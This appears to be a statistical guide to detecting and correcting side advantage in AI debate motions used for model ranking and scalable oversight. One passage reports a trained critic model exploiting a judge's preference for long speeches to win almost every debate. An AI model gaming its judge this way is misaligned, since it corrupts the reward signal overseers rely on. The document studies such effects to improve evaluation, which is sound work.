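# Detecting and correcting side advantage in AI debate motions

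## What side advantage is and why it matters

In an AI debate, two language models argue over a statement called the motion, such as "Schools should ban smartphones". One model, the proposition, argues for the motion, and the other, the opposition, argues against it. They exchange speeches for a fixed number of rounds, usually under a word limit. A judge, who may be a person or a third language model, then reads the transcript and picks the winner.

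Debate formats differ mainly in what each debater can see and when. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the speech the first has just made. In a simultaneous debate, both write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the simultaneous form, with three rounds and at most 150 words a speech. Its debaters, like those in much of the research, argued for rival answers to a question rather than for and against a motion, but the same structure applies if each answer is treated as a side.

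Such debates are used to rank models. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban had models debate each other with another model as judge, and the resulting rankings were close to popular ones based on human opinion. The LLM Debate Benchmark, a public leaderboard, also ranks models by judged debates.

The other use is oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than whoever is checking them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed using debate for this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, each trying only to win, and a human decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. If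 the claim holds, a judge can be weaker than the debaters and still reach the right answer.

Debate has since helped judges in some experiments. Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. The gains are less consistent when the debaters hold no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while weaker language model judges mostly made no comparable gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit for three of five pairings of debater and judge.

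Both uses treat a verdict as evidence of which debater is better or which answer is right, but it is poor evidence if one side would have won regardless. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an extreme case. A model was trained on the verdicts of a weaker judge, playing both the author of a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic who attacked it. In early runs the critic had no word limit, and its speeches grew longer. The judge favoured long speeches, so the critic won on almost all prompts. A reward that is the same for good and bad solutions can't train the model to write better ones. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer kept the game balanced, and debate training then left the model less able to exploit the judge's errors than training without an opponent did. The critic's advantage came from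 its role in the game, but in an ordinary debate one side's advantage can come from the motion.

### Putting skill and side on one scale

Side advantage is how much more likely the proposition is than the opposition to win a debate on a given motion when the debaters are equally skilled. It is negative when the opposition is more likely to win. A motion is lopsided when its side advantage is too large for the motion set's purpose.

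An overall tally of wins can hide side advantage. If one motion favours the proposition and another favours the opposition just as strongly, the proposition wins half of all debates between equals, though neither motion is fair. So the analyst has to measure side advantage for each motion separately. Side advantage also depends on the judge, and judges differ a great deal. Kargi and Salinas (2026) note in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that the win rate of Gemini-2.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, is 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another.

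Percentages are an awkward unit for side advantage because they do not add. A debater who already wins 90% of the time cannot gain another 20 points from an easy side. Log-odds have no such ceiling. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% chance of winning has a log-odds of ln(0.5/0.5), or 0, and a 62% chance has a log-odds of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. A log-odds of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance and a log-odds of 2 to 88%. Swapping winning and losing flips the sign, so −2 corresponds to 12%. A log-odds of x converts back to a chance p by the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

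The Bradley–Terry model gives every debater one skill number, and the log-odds that one debater beats another equal the difference between their numbers. Suppose A has skill 0.5, B has 0 and C has −0.5. Then A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to all three numbers would not change the predictions. In practice, analysts start from a record of wins and losses and look for the skill numbers that make that record most probable. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same numbers in other units. Kargi and Salinas give the conversion as 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × skill, so a gap of 0.5 in log-odds equals about 87 Elo points.

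The plain model has no place for the motion. The simplest extension adds one number for each:

log-odds that the proposition wins = skill of proposition − skill of opposition + side advantage

When the debaters are equally skilled, their skills cancel and only the side advantage is left. A side advantage of 2 therefore means the proposition wins 88% of these debates.

### What swapping sides repairs

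The usual precaution is a swapped pair, in which the same two debaters argue the motion twice and switch sides for the second debate. Irving and colleagues suggested doing the same with speaking order, so that each agent goes first once. Khan and colleagues flipped the assignments and averaged the two win rates because some answers are easier to defend than others. This precaution is sound but more limited than one might expect.

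As an illustration, suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds. The figures here follow from the formula above if the two debates of a pair are independent. On a balanced motion, A wins about 62% of the time from either side. On a motion with side advantage 2, A's log-odds are 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 as proposition, a 92% chance of winning, and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 as opposition, an 18% chance. A's average chance of winning across the two sides is 55%.

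| Side advantage | A wins as proposition | A wins as opposition | A's average | A wins both | Each wins one | B wins both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 7% | 90% | 3% |

Swapping sides makes the contest fair because no debater can climb the ranking by drawing the easier side. Two equal debaters will each average exactly 50% in expectation, however lopsided the motion is, and the better of two unequal debaters will always average more than 50%.

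Swapping sides does not recover the information that a lopsided motion loses. When a pair of debates splits, each debater has won once, and on a lopsided motion both wins usually come from the same side. Such a split reflects the motion and doesn't show which debater is better. The chance of a split rises from 47% on a balanced motion to 77% at side advantage 2, while the chance that A wins both debates falls from 39% to 17%. Pairs with a double winner are as trustworthy as before, since A wins about 73% of them on either motion, but there are fewer of them. Collecting 100 is expected to take about 190 pairs on the balanced motion and about 430 on the lopsided one.

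The same thing happens with exam questions that are far too hard or far too easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) values a test question by its Fisher information, which is roughly how much an answer narrows down the ability of whoever gave it. Fisher information is highest when the question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. The equivalent for a debate is p(1 − p), where p is a debater's chance of winning. It is 0.235 for each debate on the balanced motion, but 0.07 and 0.15 for the two debates on the lopsided one. Kargi and Salinas find a similar problem in leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. If that opponent is much too strong or too weak, the nearly one-sided results "poorly distinguish candidates". A lopsided motion creates this problem with any opponent, because it makes the opponent too strong on one side and too weak on the other.

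In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. This is possible because Go has a score, but debate verdicts are mostly win or loss. Irving and colleagues wrote that noisy verdicts can serve the same purpose as a score if the noise is large enough relative to the first player's advantage, but at a side advantage of 2 or 3 there is little noise left.

Averaged win rates also understate the skill gap. Converting A's 55% win rate to log-odds gives a gap of 0.21 (37 Elo points), but the true gap is 0.5 (87 Elo points). This happens because the same skill gap changes the chance of winning less when that chance is near 0% or 100%. On the balanced motion, A's extra skill raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%. On the lopsided motion, the same skill raises it from 88% to 92% on the easy side and from 12% to 18% on the hard side.

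Khan and colleagues fitted their Elo ratings to averages of this kind. If every pair of debaters argues the same motions, the ratings are still in the right order, apart from chance, but the gaps between them are too small. If debaters meet on different motions, the order can also be wrong. Suppose a new debater, D, is better than B by 0.8 but meets B only on the motion with side advantage 2. D averages 59%, less than the 62% that A earns against B on the balanced motion, although D is better than A.

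Few published figures show how lopsided real motions are, but a side advantage of 2 is not implausible. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran four models against each other on 145 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas. In the simultaneous debates, every pair argued both stances, and a single judge model gave 24 verdicts on each question. On average, 84.5% of a question's verdicts went to the same stance, whichever model defended it. If that were the favoured side's chance of winning between equally skilled debaters, the side advantage would be about 1.7 in one direction or the other. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because even 24 coin tosses would put about 58% of the verdicts on one stance on average.

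### What can make a record lopsided

A lopsided record can have causes other than the motion itself. In one large sample of debates between people on debate.org, the side against the motion won 62.1% and the side in favour won 36.9%. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) attributes this gap mainly to the side against often speaking last.

The content of a motion can give one side more to prove, as when the proposition must defend a complete ban and the opposition need only show that a milder rule would be enough. Speaking order can favour either the first or the second speaker. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), the 369 human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side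 spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, though the study used only four detective stories, two in each order. The judge may also have a prior, meaning a leaning on the motion before the debate starts, and Carro and colleagues suspect that this largely explains why their judge kept returning to the same stance. Debaters have leanings too, and all four models in those experiments earned higher ratings when they argued for what they already believed. Finally, where a motion has a correct answer, the debater arguing for it has the truth to work with. Khan and colleagues found this advantage in their ratings, and it is the only one of the five that oversight depends on.

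## Planning the debates: swapped sides, many debater pairs and enough runs

If the proposition opens every debate on a motion, its wins may come from its side or from speaking first, and running more debates the same way won't show which. So before the first run, the analyst has to decide who argues each side, who opens, who judges and how the judge sees the speeches.

The LLM Debate Benchmark takes some of these precautions but not others. Two models debate a topic for ten turns. The proposition always speaks first and the opposition last, and a panel of judge models decides the result. The models then swap sides and debate the topic again. The project publishes its judges' decisions, so anyone can count how often the proposition won on each topic, though it is harder to tell what that count measures.

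### Swapping sides and speaking order

Suppose models A and B debate one motion. Let g be A's skill minus B's, s the motion's side advantage, and f the advantage of opening, which is negative if closing is better. Two sides and two speaking orders make four possible debates. Adding f to the earlier formula gives the proposition's log-odds of winning each one.

| Debate | Proposition | Opening speaker | Log-odds that the proposition wins |
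|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | g + s + f |
| 2 | B | B | −g + s + f |
| 3 | A | B | g + s − f |
| 4 | B | A | −g + s − f |

The benchmark runs debates 1 and 2, which suits ranking models because A's log-odds of winning are g + s + f in debate 1 and g − s − f in debate 2, and these average to g. But the two debates can't separate the topic's effect, s, from f, because the proposition's log-odds average s + f. If the proposition wins 38% of the time between equal models, the topic may favour the opposition by 0.5 in log-odds, or the topic may be balanced and the panel may favour the closing speaker by 0.5. If f is the same for every topic, the benchmark's counts can still show which topics favour the proposition more than others, but not which topics are balanced.

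Debates 1 and 4 cost the same and avoid the problem. A opens both, once for the motion and once against it, and the proposition's log-odds average s. But A's own log-odds now average g + f, so each model should open in half of its pairings. Running all four debates separates g, s and f within a single pairing, which is worth the money when the motion matters.

The detective-story study by Liu and colleagues had a similar gap because it used only one speaking order for each story, so the effect of speaking first can't be separated from differences between the stories. Balancing the order across debates doesn't remove its effect from any single debate. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, every model argued both stances and opened at least once, but the second speaker still had an advantage in sequential debates.

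In a simultaneous debate, the analyst can also vary the order in which the judge reads the speeches without running a new debate. Neither speech in a round replies to the other, so the judge can give one verdict with the proposition's speech first and another with the opposition's first. In a sequential debate, this would put replies ahead of the speeches they answer, so the analyst can vary only the debaters' labels and the order in which the judge's instructions name the debaters.

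| Change | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters exchange sides, proposition still opens | Skill gap | Order effect, one pairing's habits, judge's prior |
| Debaters exchange sides, same debater opens both times | Skill gap and speaking order | One pairing's habits, judge's prior |
| Judge sees the speeches or labels in reverse order | Preference for whatever appears first on the page | Effect of speaking first, judge's prior |
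| Other models debate | Part of each model's habits | Habits that the models share |
| Other judges decide | Part of each judge's prior | Leanings that the judges share |

None of these changes removes the advantage of being right, and measuring that takes extra matches on motions with known answers.

### One model against itself, or many pairs

The easiest way to remove the skill gap is to have a model debate its own copy. This makes g zero, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate skill and only has to change the speaking order. Evenly matched debates are also the most informative. By the p(1 − p) measure, a debate on a balanced motion provides 0.25 units of information when the debaters are equally skilled but only 0.105 when the gap is 2, so the mismatched pair needs about 2.4 times as many debates to provide the same information. An analyst who uses different models should pair those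 of similar skill.

Self-play measures side advantage for only one model. Suppose a model knows many arguments against banning smartphones in schools and few in favour. Both copies have the same gap in their knowledge, so the opposition keeps winning and the motion looks lopsided, even though another model might have argued both sides equally well. More runs with the same model make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

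Some evidence on judges suggests that near-copies of a model share blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared two judges that came from the same Qwen model and the same training, with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Near-copies probably share blind spots when debating too, although this evidence comes from judging.

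Results from many different pairs are more likely to hold for the next model, but they take more debates. Five models make ten pairs, and some will be badly matched. A compromise is to have several models each debate copies of themselves. Suppose every model has one strength when arguing for a motion and another when arguing against it, and the log-odds of a debate are the difference between the two strengths in play. Then the proposition's average log-odds over a swapped pair of debates between A and B equal the average of its log-odds in A's and B's self-play. Under that assumption, self-play by eight models gives as much information about the motion as all 28 pairings among them. The assumption fails if, say, A's arguments work well against A's style but badly against B's, so a few mixed pairs are worth running as a check.

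The same debaters should argue every motion in the set. Otherwise, an apparent difference between two motions may come from differences between the models that debated them.

### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems to

Extra judges look like a bargain, because they can read transcripts that already exist. The catch is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The Kish formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

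effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found a ρ of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The first five were equivalent to about 2.0, and at that correlation even a very large panel could not exceed 2.6.

Strong judges can also make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with a known better answer. Each was right about 92% of the time on one dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five small open-weight models raised that to 3.8. An analyst with one frontier judge may learn more from adding a cheap, different model than from adding a second frontier model. The mixed panel's majority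 was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges on the first dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on the second (71.3% against 68.0%). These figures measure errors on questions with right answers, so judges' leanings on a contested motion could be more or less alike.

Each debate should therefore count as one observation, however many judges vote on it. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons and tested whether one set of responses was better. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each comparison once. Counting verdicts separately in a debate study would likewise make balanced motions look lopsided. If three judges' votes on a debate correlated at 0.56, then 190 verdicts from about 63 debates would carry about as much information as 90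 independent ones.

Every judge should also read debates on every motion. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the analysis of variance for such designs. When the same judges score every response to a prompt, a judge's general generosity doesn't affect the comparison between responses. Likewise, a judge who favours propositions in general shifts all motions equally, so the comparison between motions isn't distorted.

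A judge's leaning on a particular motion is harder to deal with, because running more debates does not reduce it. A judge who dislikes smartphone bans will still dislike them in the thousandth debate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds the same problem in benchmark scores, where one component is a judge's particular taste for a particular system. Only adding judges reduces that component, however many test items are run. If one fixed panel will judge the real contest, the leaning doesn't matter much, and the analyst should use that panel. Claims about the motion in general need a wider range of judges.

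### How many debates one motion needs

The standard error is the typical distance between the proposition's win rate in a sample of debates and its true win rate. Near an even split, it is about 0.5 / √n, where n is the number of independent debates. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many debates, so it falls from 10 percentage points with 25 debates to 5 with 100.

Planning also requires a choice of power, which is the chance that the test detects a side advantage of a given size. A common target is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that a balanced motion has a 5% chance of a false alarm. To count as significant, the observed share has to lie 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 80% of samples to get past that line, the true share has to lie about 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. With a true split of 60:40, the 10 points between 60% and 50% must equal 2.8 standard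 errors:

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 196

Allowing for the slightly smaller spread at 60:40 reduces this to 194, so roughly 190 debates are enough. Detecting a larger advantage takes far fewer debates.

| Proposition's true share of wins | Side advantage (log-odds) | Independent debates for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | about 780 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 190 |
| 73% | 1 | about 35 |
| 88% | 2 | about 12 |

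So the analyst first has to decide how large a side advantage must be to matter. A set of motions for a rough ranking can probably tolerate 55:45 splits, and detecting those would take about four times as many debates as detecting 60:40 splits. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation for comparisons between two models. It also offers a simulation for when the models' results are correlated because the same items are hard for both. A short simulation is also safer for debates when the same models and judges appear in several of them.

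### Why repeats count for less

These numbers assume independent debates. Running the same two debaters before the same judge 190 times gives a precise result for those debaters and that judge, but it is much weaker evidence about the motion, because every run shares the same blind spots and the same prior.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzes the equivalent problem for exam questions. If questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Ignoring this kind of dependence can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once Miller accounted for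 questions that shared a passage.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same programming task. By the Kish formula, ten such runs give only as much information as 1.0 to 1.6 independent runs. No comparable figure seems to have been published for debates. Debates are probably less repeatable, but repeated runs can still add much less information than independent ones. Suppose a motion is balanced overall, but its side advantage varies between combinations of debaters and judge with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Two runs of one combination then correlate at about 0.17. At that correlation, 190 debates give as much information as about 75 independent debates if they are spread over 19 combinations, but only about 26 if they are spread over five.

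New combinations should therefore take priority over repeats, though a few repeats are useful. With only one run per combination, nobody can tell how much of the variation is due to chance and how much to the combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs of everything for that reason. In a debate study, running a small sample of combinations three times each may be enough.

Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can make repeats look more consistent without making them more informative. A judge that would otherwise pick the proposition 60% of the time on a given transcript picks it every time at temperature zero, which exaggerates a slight preference. Miller advises against the practice and gives a true-or-false example in which it triples the variance that resampling can't remove. When the judge answers without reasoning first,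 the analyst can record the probability it assigns to the proposition, here 0.6, instead of a win.

### What the benchmark's numbers can support

The LLM Debate Benchmark's June 2026 snapshot lists 683 topics, 678 of which have at least one rated swapped pair. It contains 1,569 such pairs, or 3,138 debates, about 4.6 per topic.

That is enough to rank models. If 30 models shared the debates equally, each would have argued about 209, and the standard error of its win rate would be about 3.5 points. The total also gives the proposition's win rate across all topics to within about 2 points. This would be an average of s + f, because the proposition always opens.

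For a single topic, 4.6 debates give a standard error of about 23 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 46 points in each direction. Even a clean sweep is weak evidence of a side advantage, because one side would win all four debates on a balanced topic 12.5% of the time. With 678 balanced topics and four debates on each, about 85 would end in a sweep by chance. Sorting the public decisions by topic and discarding the most one-sided would therefore remove many fair motions.

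The human study by Liu and colleagues had the same limit. It tested four rhetorical techniques, including jargon and sheer length. Across all judges, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, a statistically significant effect (p = .002). The estimates for each technique were about as large, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because only a fraction of the judges had seen each one.

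### A cheap first pass

Running 190 debates on each of the benchmark's 678 topics would take about 129,000 debates, roughly 41 times as many as it has now. Most of them would be spent on topics that turn out to be fine. It makes more sense to run a few debates on every topic, then many more on those that look suspect.

One workable first pass uses five models of similar skill. They make ten pairs, and each pair holds two debates on the motion, exchanging sides while the same model opens both times. Each model opens in two of its four pairings. That makes 20 debates per motion, with skill and speaking order balanced. The analyst then flags any motion on which one side has won 13 or more. If the debates are independent and the models equal, the rule works as follows:

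| True side advantage, in either direction | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 44% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

The rule is deliberately loose because a false flag means running some extra debates, while a missed lopsided motion stays in the set. It misses more than half of 60:40 motions, so it isn't a good rule for anyone who needs to catch them.

Flagged motions go to a second pass with more models and judges. Ten models make 45 pairs, so each motion gets 180 debates if every pair holds all four. That would detect a 60:40 split about 77% of the time if the debates were independent. They won't be entirely independent, because each model takes part in 36 of them.

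The final estimate of side advantage should use only debates from the second pass. A motion that passed the filter because one side won 14 of 20 debates was probably helped by luck, so including those debates would exaggerate its side advantage. Researchers should also fix the number of debates in advance, because checking after every debate and stopping at the first significant result would make many balanced motions look lopsided.

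Suppose there are 100 motions, of which 80 are balanced and 20 have a side advantage of 1 in either direction. The first pass takes 2,000 debates and flags about 21 of the balanced motions and 17 of the lopsided ones. The second pass on these takes about 6,900 more. The total is about 8,900 debates, compared with 18,000 for running the full design on every motion, but the first pass misses about three of the 20 lopsided motions.

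In a ten-turn debate with speeches of 300 tokens (about 225 words), the debaters write 3,000 tokens and read about 13,500, since each speaker rereads the transcript so far. Three judges read another 9,000. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the two-pass plan costs about $1,000 and the full design about $2,000. Models that reason at length before each speech could make both several times more expensive. An extra verdict on an existing transcript costs about a cent, compared with nearly nine cents for the debate itself, so it makes sense to add a second or third judge before cutting the number of debates, as long as the extra verdicts aren't counted as extra debates.

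## Estimating the side advantage of each motion

The easiest estimate of a motion's side advantage is the proposition's win rate over its swapped pairs. As a running illustration, suppose an analyst runs 40 swapped pairs on "Schools should ban smartphones", with speaking order balanced, and gets these results:

| Result of the pair | Pairs | Proposition wins | Opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same debater wins both debates | 18 | 18 | 18 |
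| The proposition wins both debates | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| The opposition wins both debates | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The proposition wins 50 of the 80 debates, or 62.5%, which is 0.51 in log-odds. Counting each pair as one observation gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 73%.

The proposition's win rate, averaged over debates in which each debater argues each side, is a good estimate if the debaters are equally skilled, but is too close to 50% if they aren't. Suppose debater A is better than debater B by 2 in log-odds and the motion's side advantage is 1. The proposition then wins 95% of debates when A argues for the motion and 27% when B does. The average is 61%, or 0.45 in log-odds, which is less than half the true side advantage.

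The remedy is to fit a Bradley–Terry model with a term for each motion, which estimates the skill gap and the side advantage together. Sports statisticians have long used this approach for home advantage. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes a version in which the log-odds of a home win equal the difference in the teams' merit plus a single home-advantage parameter. In a debate, side replaces venue, and each motion has its own parameter.

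### An estimate that needs no skill ratings

With swapped pairs, the analyst can estimate the motion's number without knowing anyone's skill. Let p₁ and p₂ be the proposition's chances of winning the two debates of a pair. If the debates are independent, the proposition wins both with chance p₁p₂ and the opposition wins both with chance (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Dividing one by the other gives the product of the proposition's odds in the two debates:

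chance that the proposition wins both / chance that the opposition wins both = p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If A is better than B by g and the side advantage is s, the proposition's log-odds are g + s when A argues for the motion and −g + s when B does. These add up to 2s, so:

s = ½ ln( pairs the proposition won twice / pairs the opposition won twice )

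In the example, this is ½ ln(16/6), or 0.49, which means the proposition wins about 62% of debates between equals. The standard error is ½ √(1/16 + 1/6), or 0.24. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.96 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of about 50% to 72%.

Because g drops out of each pair separately, it can differ between pairs. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) uses the same algebra to split a table of log-odds between teams into skill, which changes sign when two teams trade venues, and home advantage, which stays the same. The estimate doesn't use a single skill number for each debater, so it also works when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, a cycle that such numbers can't describe.

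The order effect cancels too, provided the same debater opens both debates of a pair.

The formula ignores the 18 pairs in which one debater won twice. This loses little precision when the debaters are well matched. If the analyst knew that the debaters were equal and used all 80 debates, the standard error would be 0.23 instead of 0.24. The formula ignores more pairs when the debaters are badly matched. When the gap is 2 and the side advantage is 1, the same debater wins both debates in 71% of pairs, so the formula uses only 29% of them.

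If either count is zero, the estimate is infinite. A common fix is to add a half to both counts. If the proposition won both debates in four pairs and the opposition won both in none, the estimate would then be ½ ln(4.5/0.5), or 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.75.

### The full regression

A regression on all the motions at once can also use debates that have no swapped partner. If A argued for a motion against B only once, the regression can correct for the gap between A and B because it has seen them meet elsewhere. It can also estimate effects that every motion shares:

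log-odds that the proposition wins = skill of proposition − skill of opposition + c + d + f × x + j

| Term | Meaning | What has to vary in the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | One number for each debater | Who meets whom, and on which side |
| c | Side effect common to all motions | Nothing more, but see f |
| d | This motion's deviation from c | Several debates on each motion |
| f × x | Order effect; x is 1 if the proposition opens and −1 if the opposition does | Who opens |
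| j | This judge's general leaning towards propositions | Judges, each reading debates on many motions |

The motion's side advantage is c + d. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that the model is a form of logistic regression, so ordinary statistical software can fit it. Each debate is one row of data, with 1 in the column for the model arguing for the motion, −1 in its opponent's column and 1 in the motion's column. Only differences between skills affect the predictions, so the analyst makes the skills add up to zero. The motion deviations (d) and the judge leanings need the same constraint, since otherwise the software could raise c and lower every d by the same amount without changing any prediction. If the proposition opens every debate, x never changes, and no software can estimate c and f separately.

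The common side effect can be large. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI judges ruled for the opposition in 71.7% of 60 debates, although the researchers had written the topics to be balanced. The opposition's advantage held across topics and pairings, so the researchers suspected the judging or the debate format and didn't use the jury for their main findings. Taken at face value, 71.7% would put c at about −0.93. An analyst who saw only one of those topics might have blamed its wording, but rewording it would probably have changed little.

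The common effect can also differ between formats. In the debate.org records that *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* uses, the side against the motion won 63.1% of three-round debates, 55.1% of four-round debates and 62.1% of five-round debates. Researchers of human debating also distinguish common effects from motion-specific ones. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reports that Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer collected twelve years of college rounds to test whether their event has an overall side bias or one specific to each topic.

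A single leaning per judge may not be enough, because judges also differ in how noisy they are. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry models to the choices of several small judge models on a set of chatbot replies. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.51 for one judge and 0.20 for another. A noisy judge makes every motion look more balanced than it is. If a judge decided 30% of debates by coin toss, a side advantage of 2 in log-odds would look like 1.2. With enough data, the analyst can give each judge a multiplier that scales all of that judge's log-odds. Otherwise it is safer to fit each judge separately and compare the results.

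The judge's probabilities, where available, can replace plain wins and losses, but they don't always help. In the same experiment, switching to probabilities lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.40 for a Mistral judge and raised it from 0.31 to 0.32 for a DeepSeek judge.

Ordinary logistic regression doubles the estimated side advantage if every swapped pair gets its own skill gap, because each gap then rests on only two debates. In the 40-pair example, it would return 0.98, or 73% for the proposition, instead of 0.49. Analysts who want a separate gap for each pair, in case a debater's skill varies from motion to motion, should use conditional logistic regression, which for a single motion gives exactly the skill-free formula.

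### Ties and margins

Some judges can declare a tie, and analysts usually choose between two models of how ties arise. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes one of them, Davidson's model, in which a tie is a third outcome that leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged. Under this model, the analyst can drop ties and lose only precision. The skill-free formula also still holds, as long as it counts only pairs in which one side won both debates.

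The Rao–Kupper model treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. Under that model, dropping ties removes close debates and exaggerates the side advantage, so the regression has to include them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fits both models to chatbot comparisons, along with extensions in which the tendency to tie varies between chatbots. The choice of model matters little unless there are many ties, in which case the analyst can fit both and see whether the side advantage changes.

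A judge who scores each speaker gives more information than one who only names a winner. The model in *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union* (2021) uses points to set a single home-advantage number so that the home teams' expected total margin equals the margin they achieved. For a swapped pair of debates, the analyst only needs to average the proposition's two margins. If the proposition finishes 3 points ahead in one debate and 1 point behind in the other, the average is 1 point in its favour, and the skill gap cancels as before. Because one judge's 3-point lead may be another's 10-point lead, the analyst needs to put the judges' scores on a common scale before pooling them.

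### What chatbot arenas add to the model

Chatbot arenas, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, already add terms to the Bradley–Terry model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a regression with features such as answer length, so that the skill scores estimate what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to Compar:IA, the French government's arena. When their regression included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20.4% higher odds of winning. When they added length and language, the figure fell to 11.0% on the same 127,092 votes. Bold text, lists and long answers tend to appear together, so the estimate for one depends on which others are in the regression. Better models may also format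 their answers better, in which case adjusting for style removes some of the real difference in quality.

Side is a much cleaner variable. It can't be a proxy for skill, because the analyst assigns it and every debater argues both sides. Adding style features to a debate regression would bring the problem back, because they can absorb part of the side advantage that the analyst wants to measure. A length term would do this if the proposition needed longer speeches to explain a complicated ban and the judge favored long speeches. Style terms may help to explain a side advantage, but they don't belong in the main estimate.

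The arena results are also a reason to publish unadjusted figures. The full adjustment moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten ranks, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that it brought the ranking closer to independent tests of capability. They recommend showing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A table of motions can likewise show each motion's raw win rate next to its estimated side advantage.

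### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

When a set has hundreds of motions and only a few debates on each, the most extreme estimates are mostly due to chance. Some are infinite because one side won every debate on the motion. Fang and colleagues note the same problem with skill estimates, which are infinite for a competitor who wins every comparison.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for finding the games that cause infinite estimates and effectively removing those games from the fit. That would be a poor choice here because it could discard the evidence on the most lopsided motions. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead adds a small penalty that keeps every estimate finite, and includes versions for home advantage and ties.

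Shrinkage keeps estimates finite and also corrects for luck. It pulls each motion's estimate towards the average of all motions, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. If true side advantages spread around the average with a standard deviation of τ, then:

weight = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

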